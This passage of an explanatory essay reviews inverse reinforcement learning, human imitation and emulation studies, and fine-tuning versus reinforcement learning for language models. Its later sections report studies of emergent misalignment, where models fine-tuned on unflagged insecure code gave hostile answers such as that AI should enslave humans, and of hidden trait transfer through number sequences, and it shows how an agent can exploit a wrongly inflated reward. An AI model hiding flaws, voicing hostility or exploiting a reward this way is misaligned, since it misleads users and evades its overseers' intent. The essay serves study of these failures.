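AIRL, the adversarial method that tries to separate the reward from a correction for what comes next, was designed for such changes. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that AIRL's developers tested whether learned rewards still work when the transitions change, and that rewards that depend only on the state generalised better.

The corridor shows how a reward that depends on the action can cause trouble. Suppose a learner has inferred the shaped reward that penalises only steps to the left, which fits the walks, and records the penalties by command. In cell 2, "left" then carries a penalty of 0.154 and "right" carries none. After someone reverses the controls, the learner keeps giving the command "right" because it is not penalised, walks left to the wall and stays there.

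The penalty for the command reflects the old transitions, because it was correct only while "left" led to a cell with a lower value. If the learner had attached the same penalties to moves between cells instead of commands, they would still cancel over a run and the learner would still take the parcel. A reward that depends only on the state can't include a penalty for a command.

This restriction rules out some real preferences, such as a driver's dislike of braking hard, unless the state records the braking. It also doesn't help with the moved parcel, because the reward for reaching cell 5 already depends only on the state.

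### Rewards that only mark the demonstrator's path

An inferred reward can also fail to transfer because it describes where the demonstrator went instead of the goal. Szot and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated point that has to move to the centre of a flat area. They gave several learners four demonstrated paths. A useful reward would rise as the point approaches the centre from any direction, but the reward fitted by maximum entropy was high only near the four paths.

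A reward that only marks the demonstrated paths makes those paths probable, as maximum-entropy training requires, and is enough to reproduce the demonstrations. But a learner that starts somewhere else finds similarly low rewards in every direction, so the reward doesn't guide it. The reward in this test depended only on position, so leaving out the action didn't prevent the problem.

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces:

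1. The learner practises briefly in the environment and updates its policy to earn more of the current reward.
2. The method compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states and calculates the squared error, as in ordinary cloning.
3. It works out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and adjusts the reward to make the error smaller.

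The cloning error therefore trains the reward, never the policy directly. The learner explores while it practises, so the reward has to guide it through states the demonstrator never visited.

On two simulated robot-control tasks, Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in the harder tests of generalisation. They also report that policies trained with their rewards generalised more than twice as well as cloned policies. The comparison with cloning reflects both how well the reward transfers and the further practice it allows, since a clone has no reward to practise with. The comparison with other reward learners is more informative because it shows that two methods can infer a reward from the same demonstrations and still differ greatly in how well it transfers.

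### Planning for many possible rewards

Even a method that generalises well has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask what a learner should do in a new environment when it can't learn more about the demonstrator's goal. The new environment may have different transitions or a new constraint, such as a limit on total cost. They sort earlier methods into three groups, which we can compare in the corridor with the parcel in cell 1. We assume that the only possible goals are "take the parcel" and "reach cell 5", each worth 1, and that the learner starts in cell 2.

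A "best-case" method picks any reward that fits the demonstrations and plans with it. If it picks the right one, it does as well as possible, and otherwise it earns no reward. Lazzati and Metelli cite several empirical studies in which this approach often failed to generalise.

A worst-case method minimises the largest expected shortfall under any of the possible rewards. Going left falls short by 0.81 if the goal was cell 5, and going right falls short by 1 if the goal was the parcel. The learner does best by choosing randomly, going left with a probability of about 55%, which limits the expected shortfall to about 0.45 in either case. This calculation is generally hard with many possible rewards, and the resulting behaviour can be too cautious.

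An "on-average" method minimises the average shortfall. With equal weights, going left falls short by 0.405 on average and going right by 0.5, so the learner goes left. If it started in cell 4, it would go right.

The on-average method lets the learner plan with a single reward, the average of the possible rewards. The best achievable return under each reward does not depend on what the learner does, so minimising the average shortfall means maximising the average return. Because returns are sums of rewards, a policy's average return under several rewards equals its return under the average of those rewards. In the corridor, this average reward is 0.5 for the parcel and 0.5 for cell 5. The *centroid* is this kind of average, taken over a whole region of rewards that fit the demonstrations.

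The direction the learner chooses depends on which reward functions it averages over. A reward of 2 for reaching cell 5 fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of 1. If we use 2 in the average, going right is worth 0.81 and going left 0.5, so the learner now goes right. Since rewards of any size can fit, the learner has to limit their size, and a common choice is to give equal weight to every reward function with entries between −1 and 1.

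Lazzati and Metelli show that this apparently neutral choice favours some policies before the learner has seen any demonstrations. At a fork, for example, one road might lead straight home and the other to a second fork. If each stretch of road has a random reward between −1 and 1, the road to the second fork is the better choice more than half the time, because the driver can then take the better of two continuations. Lazzati and Metelli replace the standard range with regions that treat equally all the policies a demonstrator might show. They derive a formula for the centroid under three models of the demonstrator, and give an algorithm that estimates it from recorded demonstrations alone.

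The centroid is a principled way to act when the demonstrator's goal is uncertain, but it doesn't reveal that goal. In the corridor example, it splits the reward equally between the parcel and visiting cell 5, a combination no demonstrator wanted.

### Learning from someone with different tastes

A learner may also want different things than the demonstrator does, in which case even perfect copying gives it the wrong behaviour. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, created this situation for 43 people in a brain scanner. Each participant first learned the food preferences of two agents, one with tastes similar to their own and one with different tastes. They then watched the agents choose between two slot machines at a time, from a set of three. The machines gave out the same three foods, but with different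 probabilities.

The participants never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices would determine a food they would be asked to eat. Simple copying works with the similar agent but leads to the foods the participant likes least with the dissimilar agent.

The solution is to infer what each machine contains. If an agent who loves raisins and hates chocolate keeps choosing machine A over machine B, then A probably gives out more raisins, and an observer with the opposite tastes should choose B. The study's term for this is inverse reinforcement learning, but unlike in earlier sections, the observer already knows what the agent wants and uses the agent's choices to learn about the environment.

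Participants chose their own best machine about equally often with both agents. With the dissimilar agent, they chose their worst machine more often and the middle one less often, and did slightly worse overall. Collette and colleagues fitted an inference model and several alternatives to these choices. For a fairer comparison, they allowed the copying model to reverse the agent's apparent preferences, but the inference model still fit almost every participant's choices better. The difference was largest for the middle machine, whose rank stays the same when the preferences are reversed.

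Activity in part of the frontal cortex also tracked how much the machines were worth to whichever agent the participant was watching. The researchers found no region that tracked how much the machines were worth to the participant. This suggests that people can keep someone else's preferences separate from their own while they learn. Doing so was easier in this experiment than it usually is, because the participants had studied the agents' preferences beforehand and could all rank them correctly.

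### When people copy and when they infer a goal

Psychologists distinguish *imitation*, repeating another person's actions, from *emulation*, inferring the goal of those actions and pursuing it. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty studied how people choose between the two in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (2019). The final version appeared as *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020).

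Participants had to work out which of three coloured tokens was valuable by watching an agent who knew the answer choose between slot machines. Each machine displayed its chances of giving each colour. The valuable colour changed from time to time without warning. On each trial, one machine was unavailable. Participants made their own choices on a third of the trials.

The two strategies also lead to different results when a machine is unavailable, much as they do when the parcel is moved. Suppose red is valuable, but the machine that gives red 75% of the time is out of use, so the agent chooses one that gives red 20% of the time. When the better machine returns, a participant who copies the agent's last choice has a 20% chance of getting red. A participant who has inferred that red is the goal can choose the better machine and have a 75% chance.

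Both the agent's past actions and the inferred colour influenced people's choices. The best account was an *arbitration* model, which shifts weight between imitation and emulation according to how reliable emulation's predictions are. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the choices of people whose data hadn't been used to fit it. Each study had 30 participants, and the researchers registered their analysis before running the second one.

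| Model | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Imitation only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Arbitration | 76.5% | 74.9% |

Charpentier and colleagues also varied how often the valuable colour changed and how clearly the machines differed. They expected frequent changes to make copying less reliable, and machines with similar odds to make inference harder. The average weight on emulation was 0.60 when the colour changed often and the machines differed clearly, and 0.47 when the colour was stable and the machines were harder to tell apart. In the replication, the figures were 0.55 and 0.43. People therefore adjusted how much they relied on each strategy, but most didn't switch completely from one to the other.

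There was also less to gain from inferring the goal when the machines were harder to tell apart. Their chances of giving each colour were then 50%, 30% and 20%, so in a case like the one above, inference would raise the chance of success from 30% to 50%, rather than from 20% to 75%.

### Observed actions as rewards

People can also let a demonstrator's actions change their own values without inferring a goal. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tested this in a simpler task. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which was more likely to win a point, and sometimes saw another player choose between the same symbols. They couldn't see whether the other player won. The researchers compared three explanations of how the observed choices affect the learner:

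- *Decision biasing* makes the learner more likely to choose the same symbol next time, but leaves the learner's values unchanged.
- In model-based imitation, the learner infers the demonstrator's values and lets them influence the choice.
- *Value shaping* raises the learner's own value for the symbol that the demonstrator chose.

In value shaping, the update for a demonstrated choice d is

Q(d) ← Q(d) + α × (1 − Q(d))

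The learner would update this way after choosing d and winning. With α = 0.2, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after one demonstration and to 0.68 after two.

Value shaping explained people's choices best when the demonstrator, a computer-controlled player, picked the better symbol 80% of the time. When it picked that symbol only 20% of the time, a model that ignored the demonstrations fitted best, so people seem to have recognised the poor demonstrator and not copied it. The two main experiments had 24 and 44 participants, and a third with 302 gave the same result.

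Decision biasing predicts that people will follow a demonstration more on their next choice than on the one after. Their actual choices didn't show this decline, which is the strongest evidence against the model.

These results are compatible with those of Collette and colleagues because the tasks rewarded different things. In this task, the learner and the demonstrator both wanted points, and the better symbol stayed the same, so raising the value of whatever a skilled player chose was enough. Inferring the player's preferences would have taken more effort for little benefit. In Collette and colleagues' task, raising the value of the agent's choices would have led people to the wrong foods when the agent's tastes were opposite to their own.

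### The cost of a flexible answer

Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2022), in *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning*, explain such differences as a trade-off between computation and flexibility. Copying an action requires little computation and no understanding of why it works. Inferring how valuable the action was to the demonstrator requires more computation. Inferring the demonstrator's rewards and beliefs about the world requires the most, but lets the learner adapt when circumstances change. They argue that human social learning is powerful because people can choose among these strategies and convert the results of one into another.

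In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) tested whether the advice that groups pass on reflects this trade-off. They divided 1,093 people into 12 small cultures of six generations each. Every participant received a written message, fished for 12 rounds and could edit the message for the next generation. The messages in the first generation recommended either the best bait, which is a procedure, or the most valuable fish, which is a goal.

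Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time. These pairings stayed fixed in half the cultures and reversed with every new generation in the other half, where anyone who followed the previous generation's bait advice would catch the valuable fish only 10% of the time. Participants didn't know about the reversals and couldn't tell which fish was truly valuable. The researchers made messages more likely to be passed on if their writers had chosen the right bait more often.

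In the final generation, these were the shares of messages that mentioned each:

| Culture | Mentioned a bait | Mentioned a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95.5% | 23.6% |
| Changing | 79.8% | 78.7% |

Messages in the changing cultures carried much more information about the goal, as predicted, but they also mentioned baits far more often than expected. Most of those mentions were about which bait caught which fish, and this information was often out of date by the time it reached the next generation. That may be why only the stable cultures clearly improved over the generations.

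The study is good evidence that a changing environment favours advice about goals, even when nobody plans for it, but weaker evidence that such advice improves performance. The participants also read instructions instead of watching a demonstrator, so they didn't have to infer the goal from behaviour.

### When a follower can plan

Simulations can separate a demonstrator's contribution from what the learner can do on its own. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, placed simulated learners in a 10-by-10 grid with walls and three rewards worth 25, 50 and 75 points. Each learner had 20 attempts, the first ten with an expert present and the rest alone. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulations.

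One group of learners used decision biasing, which mixed the learner's own choice of action with a tendency to move towards the expert's last position. A second group used value shaping, in which the learner added a bonus to its own Q value for every action it saw the expert take. Neither method involved inferring what the expert wanted. A third group learned alone.

Half the learners in each group were *model-free*, meaning they updated Q only from the steps they actually took. The other half, the *model-based* learners, also learned how actions change the state, and between real steps they updated Q from imagined ones.

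| Learner | Expert leaves | Two rewards also swap | Starting points also move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision biasing, model-free | collapses | collapses | collapses |
| Decision biasing, model-based | keeps improving and overtakes both value-shaping learners | drops, then recovers | no initial dip |
| Value shaping, model-free | stays stable | drops, but ends with more accurate values than the solo learners | dips briefly, then recovers |
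| Value shaping, model-based | stays stable | drops, then recovers | dips briefly, then recovers |

After the expert left, the model-free follower did worse than a model-free learner that had never seen an expert. Keßler and colleagues suggest that the follower had explored little beyond the expert's routes, so its values elsewhere were poor. The model-based follower had taken similar routes, but it could use its map of the grid to calculate better values once it was no longer drawn towards the expert.

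The corridor helps to explain how a value-shaping learner can correct misleading old values without a map. Suppose the parcel is in cell 1, and a learner with the old Q table steps left once from cell 2 and takes it. If the learner moves the old value halfway towards the new result, the value of stepping left rises to 0.828, just above the 0.81 for stepping right, so the learner now prefers to go left. This only works if the learner receives rewards in the new situation and sometimes tries an action that its table ranks lower. The simulated learners kept receiving rewards throughout the test, whereas a pure clone receives none.

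The two followers may also have differed because the model-based one took the walls into account when it moved towards the expert, while the model-free one measured distance as if there were no walls. The model-free follower was therefore worse at both following and planning, and the simulations don't show how much each weakness contributed. They also didn't include a learner that infers rewards, or test the learned maps harder by moving the walls.

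Keßler and colleagues speculate that planning ability could explain a difference between species. Humans often copy actions that serve no purpose, whereas chimpanzees tend to copy the goal. Copying actions may be less of a disadvantage for humans if they can later use that experience to plan for themselves. The researchers haven't yet tested their predictions on people.

How well a learner adapts to a new situation depends on whether it has a map and can keep learning, as well as on what it took from the demonstrator. Ranking rewards above values and values above policies is therefore too simple. Value shaping beat decision biasing among the model-free learners, but decision biasing did better among the model-based learners once the expert had left. Even the clone in the corridor could find the moved parcel if it treated the copied actions as a first guess, knew the map and received a reward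 for taking the parcel.

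## What do language models show about the two approaches?

Engineers train language models both to copy answers and to optimise rewards, so these models are useful for comparing the two approaches. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It then usually goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to reproduce written answers to a set of prompts. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

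*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of the sky, with the written answer "The color of the sky is blue". Fine-tuning splits this into seven state-action pairs. The demonstrated action is "The" after the question alone, "color" after the question and "The", and so on. If the model gives each of the seven words a probability of 0.9, its log loss is 7 × 0.105, or about 0.74, and it would produce the whole answer about 48% of the time.

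Text differs from driving or robotics in two relevant ways. The transitions are known exactly, so a model can practise without a simulator. But an ordinary language model can't delete a token, so after writing something false it can at best add a correction, whereas the walker in the corridor can turn round after a wrong step.

### Where the reward comes from

Researchers train language models on rewards from three sources:

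| Source | What the data contain | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | written answers | a reward that explains why the demonstrator wrote them |
| Human preferences | pairs of answers, with the one a person preferred | a reward that explains the person's judgements |
| Automatic checks | problems whose answers a program can test | nothing, because the program supplies the reward |

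Many of the best-known comparisons take the reward from preferences or automatic checks instead of learning it from demonstrations. They show what optimising a reward can add to cloning, but they are indirect evidence about inferring a reward from observed behaviour.

### Inferring a reward from the same answers

The most direct comparison comes from Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned models on fixed sets of written answers in the usual way, and trained others on the same answers with IQ-Learn and GAIL. They rewrote the IQ-Learn loss for a token a as

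−log π(a|s) + λ × (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and the bracket contains the implied reward. A larger λ gives later parts of an answer more influence on how the model learns the earlier parts.

The tasks were school mathematics problems, two kinds of summary and English-to-German translation, and the models had up to 3 billion parameters. Wulfmeier and colleagues describe the gains in task performance as small but notable, with the clearest in mathematics. The IQ-Learn models also gave more varied answers. The gains were larger for longer answers and smaller datasets, as one would expect if compounding errors are part of the problem. On the smallest summarisation dataset, the clone got worse as training went on, but the IQ-Learn model did not.

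Letting the model practise on its own text made its answers more varied but hardly improved their quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues say this is because a model can't take back a mistake. GAIL was less practical because it had to start from a cloned model and was very hard to stabilise on one of the two model families.

They also tested whether the inferred rewards were higher for better answers. The rank correlation between a model's total inferred reward and a standard quality score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, where only the final number counts. Rewards taken directly from the plain clone had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The inferred reward therefore contained useful information that the clone's probabilities didn't show directly. However, the summary score measures word overlap with a human summary, so a high correlation may only mean that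 the reward is higher for text that resembles the demonstrations.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) argues that a fine-tuned model learns more than mimicry. It shows that, without discounting, fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn, and it recovers a reward for each token by comparing the fine-tuned model with a baseline. Watson and colleagues derived a reward from a cloned robot policy in a similar way. The token rewards show which tokens the model favours, but they may not reflect why the demonstrator chose them.

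### A classifier that learns the wrong difference

Sun and van der Schaar also inferred a reward by training a classifier. If the classifier compares the demonstrator's answers with the model's, as in GAIL, and the demonstrator is a person or a stronger model, the easiest differences to detect may be favourite verbs or formatting. Optimising such a reward would teach the model to copy those habits without improving its answers. Christiano's game player, which chases stars because only the human could collect them, has the same problem.

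They solved this by using answers from the fine-tuned model as good examples and answers from the same model before fine-tuning as bad ones. Both sets come from the same underlying network, so there are fewer irrelevant differences for the classifier to rely on. The resulting reward favours the changes that fine-tuning made, and training on it can push the model further in the same direction.

GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for prompts that test harmlessness and 42,700 for prompts that test helpfulness. The researchers then let the fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and used the inferred reward to pick one. A GPT-4 judge compared these picks with the plain fine-tuned model's answers:

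| Picks using the inferred reward, compared with | Task | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the fine-tuned model | harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| the fine-tuned model | helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| picks using a reward from human preferences | harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| picks using a reward from human preferences | helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The inferred reward did about as well as one learned from preference data. The wins over the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret, because generating several answers and picking one uses more computation than generating a single answer. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The models were also small by 2024 standards.

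*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applied a related method to written reasoning. Its classifier counts a model's reasoning as good if it reaches the same answer as the demonstrator. Bad examples include reasoning that reaches a different answer and demonstrations with deliberately inserted errors. Training on the classifier's reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task. One model's score on school mathematics rose from 70.1% to 85.8%.

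That count uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, which favours the new method, and at least one of the wins is within the margin of error. The version that scored the reasoning only at its last token was best in seven cases. On the mathematics task where it reached 85.8%, a version that scored every token reached only 38.4%. Since the classifier learned from whether final answers matched, much of the benefit may come from something close to an answer check. The method needed no outside checker, but the results don't show that the model learned what makes each step of an expert's reasoning good.

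### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of fine-tuning ("SFT") and reinforcement learning ("RL"), with automatic checks as the reward for RL. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king were all worth 10 during training, but 11, 12 and 13 at test time, and the new values were given in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use commands such as "left". The researchers also tested visual changes, using cards of the other colour or routes in other cities.

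Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and received the same amount of additional computation in the rule tests.

| Change at test time | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New commands, route as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
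| New commands, route as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Other card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The scores for the new commands count correct steps rather than completed routes. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is still remarkable, because further fine-tuning destroyed an ability the model already had.

Reinforcement learning also depended on fine-tuning. Without it, the model in the card game wrote such rambling answers that the checker couldn't score them, and every run failed. When the starting model had already been fine-tuned for too long, reinforcement learning couldn't repair the damage. The model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Training improved performance under the new card values by 0.48 percentage points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage therefore came from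 the checker and the chance to try again.

### The method or the demonstrations?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to the demonstrations. They trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt required numbers instead, the clone scored zero.

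To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the test in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words. The clone solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play but ignored the instruction, because nothing in training had required it to use that part of the prompt.

The remedy was to give the four moves random names in every training example and state the names in the prompt. Harder puzzles needed another change, namely demonstrations that included written reasoning and not just the move. These are the success rates for one of the two models:

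| Training | Original puzzles | Moves named by numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on moves | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| with varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| with both | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Cloning therefore does not have to score zero on the kind of test Chu and colleagues used. As with the moved parcel, a learner can adapt only to features that its training taught it to read. But the written reasoning came from a model that had learned each task by reinforcement learning. The comparison shows that a clone can generalise well when it learns from such a demonstrator, but not whether it could do so from ordinary answers.

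In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same issue on a larger scale. They trained a model on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per problem did worse, but it had much less data, because reinforcement learning tried eight answers per problem.

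The gap nearly disappeared when Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000. When they added incorrect answers, for a total of about 138,000, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning. They suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful steps. They also found that the larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which the model then used to solve more problems. With the best mixture of data, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

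Nine tenths of that mixture came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. That model was a better source than a larger and stronger one, probably because its answers were closer to what the learner would write. An engineer who has only a fixed set of human answers can't use this method.

The dispute continues. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities instead of whether it gains new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats the gap as real for models that process images, and tries to narrow it by filtering the training data. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that findings on combining the methods also conflict, and that one group found software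 bugs were behind some reported improvements over simple fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Both the original slogan and the claim that the choice of method makes no difference are too broad.

### When checking is easier than writing

Learning a reward model first can help even without extra data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, using human preferences between summaries. One can train a policy directly on these preferences, or train a reward model on them and then optimise the policy against it. The second method can't add information, because the reward model is trained only on the same preferences.

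They prove that under ideal conditions it makes no difference at all. Suppose that every reward model gives an answer the score

r(answer) = log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + …

for some policy π that the learner could represent. Fitting the reward and then finding its best policy, with a bonus for entropy, gives the same policy as fitting π directly.

In practice, training a reward model first led to better summaries than training the language model directly on the preferences. Swamy and colleagues used the same starting model, preferences and training algorithm for both methods. In the reward-model method, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new training pair. A GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often with this method than with direct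 training, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of data.

One proposed explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, to recognise a solution to a maze, a learner only has to know that a path must reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas to act it needs the right direction in every cell. If training finds simple functions more easily, the learner will need fewer examples for the checker than for the policy, and its search for a policy can then focus on those that are best for a simple reward. This is close to Ng and Russell's argument that a reward describes a task more briefly than a policy does.

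The explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. The detour improved the results by about 1 percentage point at most.
- They rewarded overlap with a particular human summary. A perfect checker would have to store that summary, and could then simply copy it out. The detour brought no improvement, although further direct training still raised the score slightly.

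The tests don't prove the explanation, because two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement of any kind. But several rival explanations did worse. For example, nearly tripling the number of practice prompts hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra practice alone makes the search easier.

By the same argument, learning Q differs from learning a reward. Q converts into a policy without any planning, so a model that learns Q is effectively learning the policy and doesn't benefit from the simplicity of the reward. This may be one reason Wulfmeier and colleagues found only small gains from IQ-Learn.

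Swamy and colleagues used preference data, so they didn't test whether a reward inferred from demonstrations would be as easy to learn. A simple checker can also be wrong about unusual answers, and a policy optimised against it may learn to produce them.

### Correcting a model on its own text

A learner can also train on its own text without inferring a reward. In *on-policy distillation*, a small model (the student) writes an answer, and a stronger model (the teacher) gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

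This is the counterpart of DAgger, with a teacher model as the demonstrator. The teacher can label millions of tokens, so no person has to be available throughout training. If the student writes a wrong intermediate result, the teacher can't remove it but can show how to notice the error and continue.

A common version minimises KL(student‖teacher), the opposite order from cloning. This is equivalent to giving the student a reward of

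log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

for each token it writes. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. AIRL has to estimate a similar ratio with a classifier, whereas here the teacher supplies its probabilities directly.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already cloned a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. A student with a strong teacher can therefore improve a great deal through practice without anyone inferring what the teacher wants. However, the comparison leaves out the processor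 time used to train the teacher, and the student will also learn the teacher's faults.

### What a clone picks up beyond the answers

In the corridor, the clone stored only the action "right" for three cells. With a pretrained language model, by contrast, changing how it answers one kind of prompt can also change how it answers others.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

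In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same flawed code but had the user request insecure code for a computer security class. This model didn't become hostile. Since the code was the same in both cases, the result suggests that the first model's hostility came from what the code implied about an assistant who would write it unasked.

Suppose the pretrained model treats the assistant as one of two characters, with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a helpful one over a malicious one. The helpful character hides a flaw in 1% of its answers and the malicious one in 50%. Each answer with a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two of them the malicious character has a probability of about 71%. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect without literally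 performing this calculation, if one adjustment that makes the model more malicious in general also makes all the examples more probable.

Later work supports this account. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that affected models contain patterns of activity corresponding to characters, including a "toxic" one that strongly controls the effect. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect. Rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning also produced it, so it isn't limited to cloning.

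In *Subliminal learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. In another test, the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned through training on flawed code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of the questions.

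The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which rules out a hidden message that any model could decode. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the two networks start with the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, a small step of imitation on any inputs can't move the student away from the teacher's parameters, and usually moves it closer. Copying some of the teacher's outputs therefore tends to copy its other traits too.

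*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Ignoring those tokens during training largely removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

These experiments show that a clone can learn more than the demonstrated actions, but not that it infers the demonstrator's goal. The student in the owl experiment acquired its teacher's preference from numbers that contained no evidence of it that another kind of model could use. The model trained on flawed code did generalise from what its examples suggested about their author, but researchers had assembled those examples for a test, so there was no malicious author whose goal it could have inferred.

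It is also unclear whether these models acquired goals. A model may give a hostile answer because it is playing a character, and it can name owls without planning to bring owls about. A stronger test, similar to moving the parcel, would give the model a task in which the same outcome requires different actions and check whether the model switches to them. Most of the evidence so far consists of single answers to questions, which can't distinguish a goal from a habit of speech.

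## What happens when an inferred reward is optimised hard?

An inferred reward is fitted to predict what the demonstrator did in the situations the demonstrator met. An agent that optimises this reward searches over everything it can do, including behaviour that appears in no demonstration, and picks whatever has the highest inferred return. If the inferred reward is too high in some situation, the search tends to favour behaviour that leads there.

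A reward can be exactly right on every demonstrated step and still fail this test. Suppose a learner has the correct reward for every step in the corridor walks, but its neural network happens to give 0.5 for each step that ends in cell 1, where the demonstrator never went. An agent that starts in cell 2 can step left and then keep pushing against the wall, for an inferred return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, compared with 0.81 for fetching the parcel. The agent's *regret*, the true return it loses compared with the best policy, is 0.81, which is the best policy's entire return. If the demonstrator had strayed into cell 1 once in every thousand steps, the average error over the demonstrator's steps would be only 0.0005.

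*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of training language models on human judgements, draws the same distinction. Besides predicting the existing labels well, a reward model has to be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation leads to. The paper lists the question of when this kind of optimisation stays safe as one of the field's most important open problems.

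### The wrong reward for the right walk

An observer with a wrong model of the demonstrator can also misread the steps that the demonstrations contain. Suppose the observer assumes the demonstrator in the corridor is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and infers a reward of 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left.

To check whether this explains the walks, consider cell 4. A step right earns 1 and ends the run. The alternative is to step left to cell 3, come back and repeat, which earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With a discount of 0.5, its return is

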